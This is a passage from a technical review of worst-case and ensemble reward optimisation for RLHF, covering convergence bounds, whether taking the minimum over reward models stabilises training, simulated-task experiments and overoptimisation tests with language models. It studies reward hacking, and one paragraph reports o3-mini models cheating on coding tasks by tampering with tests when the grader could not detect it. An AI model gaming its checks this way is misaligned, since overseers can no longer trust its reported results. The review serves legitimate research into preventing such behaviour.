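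In stochastic gradient descent ascent, each update takes one noisy step for the policy and one for the opponent. Lin and colleagues prove that it needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁸ sampled gradients to find an ε-stationary point, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. The opponent's step size has to be larger than the policy's by a factor of order 1/ε⁴, so that the opponent's weights can keep up with the changing policy.

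Other methods have better bounds. Lin and colleagues list one by Rafique and colleagues that needs about 1/ε⁶ sampled gradients when the payoff is linear in the opponent's choice, as it is for an ensemble. But that method uses nested loops and is more complicated to implement.

Subtracting a penalty of (τ/2) Σ wᵢ² from the opponent's payoff, where wᵢ are its weights, also helps. The penalty gives the opponent a unique best choice and makes the worst-case return smooth, but introduces an error of at most τ/2. The bound for stochastic gradient descent ascent falls to κ³/ε⁴, but κ is proportional to 1/τ, so halving τ multiplies the bound by eight.

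These guarantees are weak in practice. They apply to a policy drawn at random from the whole run, not to the last policy. They also require unbiased gradients with bounded variance, which common training methods don't provide. PPO's limit on the size of updates and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can both bias the gradient.

A stationary point may also be a bad policy. In the two-response example, if a network outputs a single number θ and p = σ(θ), the slope of the worst-case return with respect to θ has size p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 the slope is about 0.001, so the policy is nearly stationary even though its worst-case return is 0.001 and the best possible is 0.5. Language models often start in such a position, because π_ref gives very low probabilities to most responses, including some good ones.

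The following table compares the main results.

| Setting | Main assumptions | What converges | What is not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level minimum | The same as for one fixed reward | Whatever converges in ordinary RLHF | A good policy-level worst case |
| Tabular game with multiplicative weights | An exact solution in every round | The average policy, with error of order 1/√T | Anything about the last policy |
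| Constrained RLHF with a KL penalty and optimistic updates | Slater's condition, exact expectations, a minimum probability for every response | The last policy, by a constant factor per update | Convergence to the optimum for neural policies |
| Constrained MDP with an entropy bonus | Slater's condition, accurate values, a tabular or log-linear policy | The policy for the final multipliers, after about 1/ε^3.5 updates | Convergence for networks trained in full |
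| Groups of people with a log-linear policy | A convex, bounded loss and unbiased samples | The worst-group loss of the average parameters, with error of order 1/√T | The last parameters, and the worst-case return |
| Neural policy with stochastic gradient descent ascent | A smooth payoff, unbiased gradients, a slow policy and a fast opponent | A random policy from the run, to near-stationarity after about 1/ε⁸ samples | The last policy, and whether a stationary point is any good |

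## Does taking the minimum stabilise training?

Convergence theorems concern whether training reaches a good policy. Yan and colleagues instead argue that taking the minimum limits how much damage a poor reward model can do during training. They prove a result only for a reward that never varies, claim that taking the minimum brings training closer to that case, and test the idea with random rewards.

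### Training on a constant reward

PPO leaves the policy unchanged if every action in every state earns the same reward c (their Lemma 1). The future discounted reward is c/(1 − γ) whatever the policy does, so the value of taking an action, Q, equals the value of being in the state, V, and the advantage Q − V is zero. PPO's objective multiplies each change in probability by an advantage, so the objective and its gradient are zero.

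The proof assumes that text generation never ends. If responses can end, a positive reward for every token favours long responses, though RLHF usually avoids this by giving one reward per response. The proof also requires exact values, whereas PPO estimates them with a second network, the critic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect critic produces non-zero advantages even when all rewards are identical. They expect the policy to oscillate at first and the KL penalty to eventually pull it back towards the starting model, but they don't prove this or say how far the policy could drift before then.

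Training can be stable because the policy learns nothing, as it does when the reward is constant. That kind of stability is attractive only when the starting model is good and the reward model is bad.

### From a constant reward to a narrower one

Yan and colleagues then argue, but do not prove, that the minimum of several rewards has a narrower range than a single reward, so training on it is closer to training on a constant reward and the model keeps more of its original ability.

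Part of this can be made rigorous. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of log π(y|x), so it shrinks as the reward's spread shrinks. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the size of this gradient is at most

6 L g × SD^(2/3)

where SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses to the prompt, L is the maximum response length, and g measures how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters. At the start of each PPO iteration, the same bound holds for PPO's gradient. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.67 lowers the bound by about 24%.

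But Razin and colleagues present this as a problem, because the gradient vanishes whether or not the policy is already good. Training can therefore get stuck on a prompt where nearly all the policy's responses are equally poor. Three of the seven datasets they examined had many such prompts, and reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts. Raising the learning rate or adding an entropy bonus didn't solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training helped. A reward with a narrower spread slows learning from correct scores as well as from wrong ones.

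The claim that the minimum narrows the reward is also false in general. Suppose a policy gives four responses equally often, and two reward models each spot a different bad one:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Model 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

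The minimum varies more than either model here, even though it works well and catches both bad responses. The mean can't widen the spread this way, because its standard deviation is never larger than the average of the models' standard deviations. A weaker bound holds for the minimum, whose highest and lowest scores are never further apart than those of the model with the widest range. To see why, suppose model j scores response b lowest of all the models. For any other response a, the minimum is at most model j's score for a, so a's lead over b under the minimum is at most its lead under model j.

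Yan and colleagues present two plots of reward distributions as evidence of the narrowing. The first uses a dataset with annotated scores to compare the rewards from individual heads of their reward model with the minimum over the heads. It mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy. According to their appendix, the second plot shows the mean of the heads, not the minimum, and they use it there as evidence that the heads' rewards are more widely distributed than those of a conventional reward model.

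### The random-reward test

To test the argument, Yan and colleagues considered the worst possible reward model, one whose scores are pure noise. They ran PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 200 steps in three ways. One run used random rewards, with each head's reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Another used the minimum of the heads' random rewards, and a control run set all rewards to zero. Performance fell on nearly all benchmarks, least with zero rewards, more with the minimum, and most with random rewards.

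This is the order the argument predicts. But the control run also declined, although by Lemma 1 it shouldn't have changed at all, so some of the damage came from something other than the rewards. The critic is a likely source. It started as a copy of a reward model, so at first it would have predicted rewards that the control run never gave.

The test also involves a different mechanism from the one in the gradient bound. If each score is a fresh random draw, every response has the same expected reward, so the expected policy gradient is zero in all three runs (ignoring the effects of PPO's clipping and of the critic). The runs differ in how noisy each update is. Without a KL penalty, small noisy updates move the parameters in a random walk, whose mean squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the variance of the reward. A lower variance therefore slows the drift, but we can't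 tell from this whether the drift makes the model better or worse.

Random rewards don't always make models worse. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), some researchers report large gains in mathematics from random rewards, while others find no consistent improvement or a decline. One proposed explanation for the gains is that clipping favours responses that were already likely, but this is disputed.

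Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the effect of training on random rewards depends heavily on the starting model and on chance. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly released 7-billion-parameter model, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, accuracy rose over 16 runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. The later checkpoint started at 13.5%, and its best run reached 80%. With that much variation between runs, a comparison of three settings needs many repetitions, and Yan and colleagues report none. The two experiments used different tasks and training methods, so Yan and colleagues' Llama runs may have varied less. Even so, their claim that a model trained on random rewards will quickly collapse is too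 general.

### Averaging narrows random rewards more

If training is stable because the reward varies less, the mean should do better than the minimum when the errors are pure noise. The mean of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with about 0.67 for their minimum. The random-reward test had no run that used the mean, so it can't show whether the benefit comes specifically from taking the minimum or would come from combining the scores in almost any way.

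The KL-regularised optimum shows what the difference in spread means for the policy. Suppose now that each response keeps its random score, so that there is a fixed reward function to optimise. For one prompt, let K(s) = log E_ref[exp(s r)], where the average is over the reference policy's responses. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and with s = 1/β its divergence from π_ref is

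KL(π‖π_ref) = s K′(s) − K(s)

If m and v are the mean and variance of the reward under π_ref, then K(s) ≈ s m + s² v/2 for small s. Substituting this gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≈ v/(2β²)

The approximation is exact when the rewards are normally distributed under π_ref. At β = 2, training on a single head moves the policy by 0.125, while training on the minimum moves it by about 0.056 and training on the mean moves it by 0.025.

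| Reward used in training | Standard deviation | Relative KL divergence, to second order | Responses scoring at least 2 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Maximum of five | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.39% |
| Minimum of five | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.033% |
| Mean of five | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.0004% |

The maximum of independent normal scores has the same spread as their minimum, because flipping the signs of the scores turns one into the other. If reduced spread were all that mattered, training on the maximum would be as stable as training on the minimum. But Yan and colleagues found in their experiments with trained heads that the minimum usually did better.

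The last column shows one possible reason. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, so the upper tail of the rewards matters more than their variance. The minimum is unusually high only when all five heads give high scores, whereas a single high score is enough to raise the maximum. But the mean has a thinner upper tail than either, so for random errors it remains the most stable choice even under strong optimisation. The entropic reward described by Hahami and colleagues moves from the mean to the minimum as the adversary's β falls, so for random errors its most cautious setting, the minimum, has a wider spread than the mean.

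Combining the heads does little to narrow the spread of rewards if the heads mostly agree. If all five are identical, their minimum, mean and maximum each have the same spread as a single head. With a correlation of 0.9 between heads, the standard deviation is 0.97 for the minimum and 0.96 for the mean, compared with 1 for a single head. The trained heads in these experiments all imitate one first-stage model, so their errors are probably much more alike than five independent draws would be.

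### Normalisation can cancel the narrowing

Because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If taking the minimum shrinks all the differences between a group's rewards by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect exactly. Standardising also makes the mean squared advantage equal to 1 in every group whose rewards aren't all identical, so if the rewards are random, the minimum, the mean and a single head all produce equally noisy updates.

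Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages over a whole batch. If the reward already includes the KL penalty at that point, narrowing the spread of the learned reward still has an effect, because it gives the penalty more relative weight. Raising β has the same effect without an ensemble.

The optimiser can also cancel the effect of narrowing. Yan and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If every gradient shrinks by a third, the steps soon return to their previous length. As Razin and colleagues point out, AdamW rescales the gradient of a whole batch rather than of each prompt, so a prompt with an unusually narrow reward still contributes less than the others. But in the random-reward test, taking the minimum narrowed the rewards on all prompts equally. AdamW should have removed most of the effect on step size, which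 makes it harder to attribute the result to smaller updates. The result could also be due to the greater relative weight of the KL penalty, or to chance.

Normalisation causes a further problem when rewards differ in reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO treats all reward estimates in a group as equally trustworthy, and gives a case where standardisation amplified the response whose score was least certain. Taking the minimum across heads can lower that response's score before normalisation if they disagree about it. This helps by changing the response's position relative to the rest of the group, which dividing by the standard deviation doesn't undo.

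### Under-scoring and over-scoring

Yan and colleagues' other defence doesn't depend on narrowing. They argue that a reward model does less harm by scoring some responses too low than by scoring some too high. Most prompts have several good answers, so if one is underrated the policy can still find another, but if it finds a bad answer that is overrated, it will learn to produce it.

They also report that, judged against annotated scores, a single head scores responses too high about as often as too low, while the minimum mostly scores them too low. This is expected when taking the lowest of several estimates. If the errors are equally spread for every response, the minimum lowers all the scores by the same amount on average, which doesn't affect the policy. The minimum only helps if it lowers the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones.

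Rare, large overestimates that differ between models meet this condition. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 worthless responses with a true reward of 0 and four good ones with a true reward of 1. Each of five reward models independently scores 1% of the worthless responses at 10 and 10% of the good ones at 0, and scores the rest correctly. About 49 worthless responses get a 10 from at least one model. Their mean scores are at least 2, so a policy that maximises the mean produces a worthless response.

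Under the minimum, a worthless response scores above 0 only if all five models overrate it, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. But a good response loses its score if any model underrates it, which happens 41% of the time. At least one of the four good responses still keeps its score 97% of the time, so the minimum nearly always leads to a good response. With only one good response, as for a question with a single correct answer, that figure would be 59%. The case for under-scoring therefore depends on how many good responses there are.

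Whether taking the minimum stabilises training also depends on the direction of the errors. In this example, the minimum varies less than the mean because it removes the large overestimates, which cause most of the spread. Suppose instead that the large errors are all underestimates. Every response deserves 0, but each model gives −10 to a random 1% of them. The variance is then about 1 for a single model, 0.2 for the mean and 4.7 for the minimum, so taking the minimum makes training noisier. It also wrongly penalises about 5% of responses.

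This explains the results with trained heads better than narrowing does. In those results, Yan and colleagues found that the mean fell between the minimum and the maximum. Optimisation selects for overestimates, so those errors matter most, and the minimum limits them more strictly than the mean or the maximum. Yan and colleagues say that their explanations of why over-scoring is worse need further validation, and acknowledge that their method can't fully prevent reward hacking if all the heads make similar errors on a prompt.

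### Does the best policy change smoothly with the rewards?

Stability can also refer to the final policy rather than the training process. A developer who retrains the reward models with new random seeds gets a slightly different set R, and hopes to end up with a similar policy.

If no reward in the set changes by more than ε, no policy's return changes by more than ε under any reward function in the set, so the highest worst-case return can't change by more than ε either. But the policy that achieves it can change completely. In the three-response example, response c gets a reward of 0.4 under both reward functions. If that rises to 0.49, the best worst-case policy is still an even split of a and b. At 0.51, the best worst-case policy always gives c, although the highest worst-case return has risen only from 0.5 to 0.51.

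*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this behaviour for a single reward function. If every state has exactly one best action, and this remains true for all nearby reward functions, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. When the set of actions is finite, like a language model's vocabulary, a small enough change in the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At a tie, however, an arbitrarily small change can make one of the tied actions the only best one. To prove this, Xu raises the optimal value of that action by ε and constructs a reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. If the policy had split its probability evenly between m tied actions, a fraction (m − 1)/m of that probability moves at once to the single best action.

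Such a jump barely lowers the reward used in training, since it switches between options of nearly equal value. It can still be harmful, because the options may differ in ways that this reward ignores. For example, two answers can be equally correct when only one follows the requested format. Xu notes that designers can take advantage of these near-ties by adding a small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length.

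Some of the evidence Xu cites is less convincing. In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader couldn't detect tampering with the tests, and did not cheat when a stronger grader penalised tampering. But the stronger grader greatly changed the reward for cheating, so the case doesn't show that a small change in reward can cause a large change in behaviour.

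Regularisation restores continuity. With an entropy bonus of weight α, Xu proves that changing the rewards by at most ε moves at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

of the policy's probability in any state. For RLHF, which has one step, the same argument with a KL penalty gives ε/(2β). At β = 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can move at most 5% of the probability. At β = 0.001, the formula gives 5, which is no limit at all. The price of this smoothness is that the policy keeps giving some probability to responses that it could have avoided.

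For several reward models, the theorem assumes that the weights used to combine them stay fixed when the rewards change, but the opponent's weights in the worst-case objective don't. The bound of ε/(2β) still applies to the response-level minimum, because if each score changes by at most ε, their minimum also changes by at most ε.

For the policy-level minimum, a weaker bound holds. Let F₁ and F₂ be the objectives before and after the change, including the KL penalty, and let π₁ and π₂ be their best policies. Write D for the share of probability that differs between these policies, averaged over prompts. The curvature of the penalty gives

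F₁(π₁) − F₁(π₂) ≥ 2βD² and F₂(π₂) − F₂(π₁) ≥ 2βD²

Since F₁ and F₂ never differ by more than ε, adding these inequalities gives 4βD² ≤ 2ε, so D ≤ √(ε/(2β)). At β = 0.1, a change of ε = 0.001 could move up to 7% of the probability, compared with 0.5% for a single reward or a response-level minimum.

The extra sensitivity is real, not just the result of a loose bound. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. One reward function scores them 0.0141 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 0.0141. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the minimum is an even split. Adding 0.001 to both scores under the second function moves the best policy to about 53.5% for the first response, even though comparisons between responses can't detect the added constant. Measuring each reward function's gain over the reference policy removes this particular change.

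## Experiments in simulated tasks

In a simulated task, the experimenter can write down the true reward r*, hide it from training and use it afterwards to score the policy. The experimenter can then check whether training for the worst case helps under r*, and whether the guarantees are useful for a policy trained in practice.

### Terrain that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) presented an early design of this kind in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never thought about.

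Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps. In this model, the designer picks a written reward with probability proportional to exp(b w·φ̃), where b measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over w. The weight on lava has no effect on behaviour in training maps without lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about that weight. The robot samples weight vectors from the distribution, uses them as its uncertainty set and plans for the worst case.

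The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A risk-averse robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. The risk-averse robot did worse because it had to infer a linear reward that matched behaviour planned from the labels, which are a non-linear function of the measurements.

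Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking a separate minimum at each step was much more robust than taking one minimum over whole paths. They suspect this is because the sample was small. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled weight vector has an independent 10% chance of heavily penalising each one. A sample of 50 vectors almost certainly contains a penalty for each terrain, but it has only about a 5% chance of containing one vector that penalises all three. The step-by-step minimum can combine penalties from different vectors, which amounts to using a larger, rectangular set of reward functions. That set is too pessimistic in theory, but it can make up for a sample that misses the true reward.

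Each sampled reward also needed a fixed zero point, and setting the average reward on the training maps to zero worked best. Every version had the weakness that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a pot of gold.

In 2020, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik proposed a less cautious objective, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning. It infers a distribution over reward functions from demonstrations, then chooses the policy that maximises λ times its expected return plus (1 − λ) times its CVaR, the average of the worst fraction ε of its returns. This is the mixed objective with the average reward function as the nominal reward and CVaR replacing the worst case. Zaynah Javed, Brown and colleagues adapted it to policy-gradient training in 2021.

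Suppose a robot can take a shortcut over unfamiliar ground, which gains 2 under nine of ten equally likely reward functions and loses 8 under the tenth, or a detour, which always gains 0. Under worst-case planning, the robot takes the detour. With ε = 10%, it takes the shortcut only if λ is above 8/9, but with ε = 50%, any positive λ is enough. Unlike the worst-case choice, both of these depend on the distribution assigning the right probability to the bad outcome.

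### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, using the set introduced earlier. It contains every reward that has correlation ρ with r̂, which they call the proxy, with both rewards rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy.

The worst reward has a closed form. Let L(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_ref(s,a), let P be the policy's nominal return, and let E_ref be the average over the reference policy's behaviour. We can split L into three parts:

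L = 1 + P r̂ + e

The remainder e has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with r̂. Its mean square is χ² − P², where χ² = Σ d²/d_ref − 1 measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. Each reward in the set can likewise be written as r = ρr̂ + √(1 − ρ²) u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with r̂. The return is then

J_r(π) = E_ref[L r] = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) E_ref[e u]

The opponent can choose only u, and the return is lowest when u points in the opposite direction to e. This gives

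min J_r(π) = ρP − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − P²)

Suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, with nominal rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and ρ = 0.6. Always giving the first response has P = 1 and χ² = 3, so its worst-case return is 0.6 − 0.8√2 ≈ −0.53. Splitting evenly between the first two responses has P = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty is zero and the worst-case return is 0.6. Because the mean, variance and correlation are all fixed, the opponent can lower the first response's reward to −0.53 only by raising the second's to 1.73, so a policy can hedge by using both.

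Every reward in the set averages 0 under the reference policy, so a policy's return is also its gain over the reference. A policy with a positive worst-case return therefore beats the reference under r*, provided that the set contains r* after rescaling.

The main baseline is occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan published in 2025. It maximises the nominal return minus a multiple of √χ², so it penalises the whole move away from the reference. The formula above subtracts P² because the part of the move along r̂ adds no uncertainty once ρ is fixed.

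Both methods need to estimate L. In continuous tasks, they do this by training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its output approximates log L. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this network. In the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4, the value that guessing would give. They trained the network for longer, which raised the total training time from about 5 hours to 10 in the traffic task and from 7 to 37 in a blood-glucose task. They also ran ORPO with the longer training and called this version ORPO*.

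### The linear variant

The full set can include implausible rewards. The linear max-min variant keeps only weighted sums of known features, r = θ·z(s,a), with no negative weights. It first transforms the features so that, under the reference policy, each has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is 0. For given multipliers λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ < 0 on the constraints, the worst weight on feature j is then

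θ_j = max( 0, q_j/(2λ₃) ), with q_j = E_π[z_j] − λ₁ E_ref[r̂ z_j] − λ₂ E_ref[z_j]

A numerical solver finds the multipliers, and PPO trains the policy on the resulting reward.

This formula doesn't quite solve the stated problem, because the transformation mixes the features, so non-negative weights on the new features can mean negative weights on the original ones. For two features with unit mean square and an average product of 0.5, a weight of 1 on the first new feature corresponds to weights of 1.12 and −0.30 on the original features. The set is also very small in the traffic task, which has three features. Fixing the mean, variance and correlation leaves at most two possible weight vectors, or a curve if the features average zero.

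Liu and colleagues say that a convergence bound for the linear variant is hard to derive directly. They argue instead that the closed form gives the exact worst reward for any policy in a tabular problem, so the algorithm alternates between exact minimisation and gradient ascent. They cite a 2020 result by Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan that such a method reaches an approximate stationary point. As with descent-ascent methods in general, that point need not be a good policy. The traffic and pandemic tasks aren't tabular, so the algorithm has to use estimates there. The opponent's weights mostly settled in the traffic task but fluctuated throughout training in the pandemic task.

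### Results under the true reward

There were four simulated tasks:

- In the traffic task, the policy controls the acceleration of cars merging onto a highway. The nominal reward uses velocity, acceleration and the distance between cars, and the true reward replaces velocity with commute time.
- In the pandemic task, it sets the level of lockdown. The nominal reward leaves out the political cost.
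- In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient. The nominal reward measures expected cost and the true reward measures health risk.
- In the tomato task, it waters plants on a grid. The nominal reward adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.

Every method trained only on the nominal reward. The average true returns were as follows, with higher being better.

| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
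|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | – |

Max-min beat the reference in all four tasks, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. But ORPO* also avoided that failure, so most of the improvement probably came from training the discriminator properly. ORPO beat max-min in the traffic and tomato tasks, although its settings had been tuned using the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The linear variant did best in the pandemic task and nearly matched ORPO in traffic.

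The worst-case returns, which leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed, look very different:

| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | 0 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 | – |

Max-min has a higher worst-case return than ORPO in every task, often by a large factor, but both are below the reference policy's 0. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, training started from the reference policy, so the worst-case return began at 0 and ended well below it. Either training moved away from a better policy, or the estimates of L were too noisy to identify one. The guarantee held in all four tasks only because it was so weak. In traffic, it allowed the policy to be up to 268 units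 worse than the reference.

The linear variant achieved positive worst-case returns over its own smaller set, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the opponent could use the true reward's features. The 0.65 is also doubtful, because the squares of the opponent's weights should add up to 1, but those of the reported weights (0.001, 0.23 and 0.02) add up to only about 0.05.

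A test on 1,000 reward functions at each level of correlation, made by sampling weights for the true reward's features, gives better evidence for max-min. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, max-min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over much of the correlation range.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small language model, with a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold score was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.12 after training on the mean of five reward models, 16.32 after max-min training and 16.51 after ORPO.

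### When the assumed correlation is wrong

The designer has to choose ρ without knowing the true correlation. If the policy's nominal return is positive, its worst-case return rises with ρ. Guessing too low should therefore be safe, since the true gain is then at least the calculated worst case, but too high a guess can put r* outside the set and remove the guarantee.

Training didn't follow this pattern. The next table gives max-min's true return for different assumed correlations.

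| Assumed ρ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.3 | −118.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.8 | −125.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 | 0.4 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 6.0 |

Across nine values of ρ in each task, max-min beat the reference policy in 13 of 36 cases. ORPO did so in 15 when its penalties were matched to the same correlations, although Liu and colleagues note that this matching covers only a narrow range of penalties.

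They attribute the poor results at low ρ to excessive caution. But a cautious policy should stay close to the reference policy, and in the tomato task the reference scores 6.0 while the policy trained at ρ = 0.1 scores 0.1. They attribute the poor results at high ρ to too much trust in the nominal reward. That explanation doesn't fit the tomato policy trained at ρ = 0.9 either, because its reported worst-case returns match the formula only if its nominal return was also below the reference's. Both results look more like training failures than consequences of the objective.

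They also evaluated trained policies at correlations not used in their training, which tests the formula. For a fixed policy, the worst-case return is a convex function of ρ, so equal increases in ρ should raise it by equal or growing amounts. The tomato policy trained at ρ = 0.4 has worst-case returns of −1.66, −1.37, −0.70 and −0.05 at ρ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With P = 0.79 and √(χ² − P²) = 1.75, the formula reproduces all four to within 0.1.

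The traffic policy trained at ρ = 0.3 scores −2,795, −268 and −82 at ρ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The score rises by about 2,530 between the first two values of ρ but only about 190 between the last two, which is impossible if all three figures use the same estimate of L. The tomato grid is small enough to estimate the occupancy measure by counting visits directly, while the traffic task relies on the discriminator. The objective therefore behaves as derived when the occupancy measure is easy to estimate, but the large traffic figures deserve little trust.

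Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from a sample of behaviour labelled with the true reward. With 100 independent labels and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. In the traffic task, max-min beat the reference when ρ was 0.3 or 0.4, but not when it was 0.5 or higher, so this interval would be too wide to show which to use. Liu and colleagues also propose minimising the largest regret over all values of ρ, but leave this for future work.

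### Eight prompts and eight responses

The smallest test of the mixed objective is a toy problem from Yan and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses. The right response to each prompt is the one with the same number, and an ideal annotator compares it with two randomly chosen wrong ones. This gives 16 comparisons, so at least 40 of the 56 wrong prompt-response pairs never appear in the data.

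PPO on a single reward model trained on these comparisons didn't find the optimal policy. Yan and colleagues trained three more reward models with different random seeds, used them as the uncertainty set and set λ = 0.4. PPO found the optimal policy with this objective.

A rough calculation shows why using several models can help. Suppose each model independently has a 5% chance of scoring each of the 40 unseen wrong pairs above the right response. A single model makes two such errors on average, while the chance that all four models make an error on the same pair is about 1 in 4,000. Averaging the models would also reduce these errors. Because the minimum was compared only with the single nominal model, the result doesn't show that the minimum was necessary.

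The problem is also unusually favourable to an ensemble because the annotator is never wrong, so the reward models share no labelling bias. In all these simulations, the experimenter decides how the true reward differs from the nominal one and can calculate whether the uncertainty set contains the true reward. For reward models trained on real human judgments, nobody has the true reward, so success in a simulated task can't show that an ensemble of them contains it.

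## Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models need a stand-in for the unknown true reward. Some researchers score the trained policy with a gold reward model that is not used in training, while others use benchmarks or human judges. A gold reward model can show overoptimisation directly, though it has errors of its own. Benchmarks have known answers, but most test knowledge and reasoning, whereas RLHF is mainly meant to produce answers that people prefer.

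The policies are small by current standards, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters in the three studies that give the most detail.

### Ensembles against a gold reward

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' 2022 overoptimisation experiment with open models and added ensembles. Their policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human preferences, labelled the better response in each pair. They trained five proxy reward models on these labels, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between annotators.

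The experiments compared a single proxy with the ensemble's mean, minimum and variance-penalised mean. With best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. Percentages of a reward score depend on where its zero lies, so the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gains. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation even at n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4, but the mean did overoptimise when labels were flipped.

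Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score. This result is more useful than the percentages because it shows that an ensemble lets the policy move further from the reference policy before the reward model's errors cause overoptimisation.

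In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL coefficient that led to its best final performance. A developer without a gold reward couldn't choose the coefficient this way, but the minimum and the variance penalty also matched or beat the average single proxy at every coefficient tested, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this choice. The main comparison averages three training seeds, and the other PPO results use one.

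Taking the minimum over the proxy reward models or penalising their variance still helped when each proxy had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, and when the amount of training data changed. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model also takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one.

Randomly flipped labels are an easy test for an ensemble, however. The response with the higher gold score still won about 75% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on those labels would learn the right ranking given unlimited data. The flips therefore act like a shortage of data. Each proxy fits noise in its training set, and different seeds can lead to different errors even though all five proxies are trained on the same wrong labels. A consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for long answers, would push all five towards the same error.

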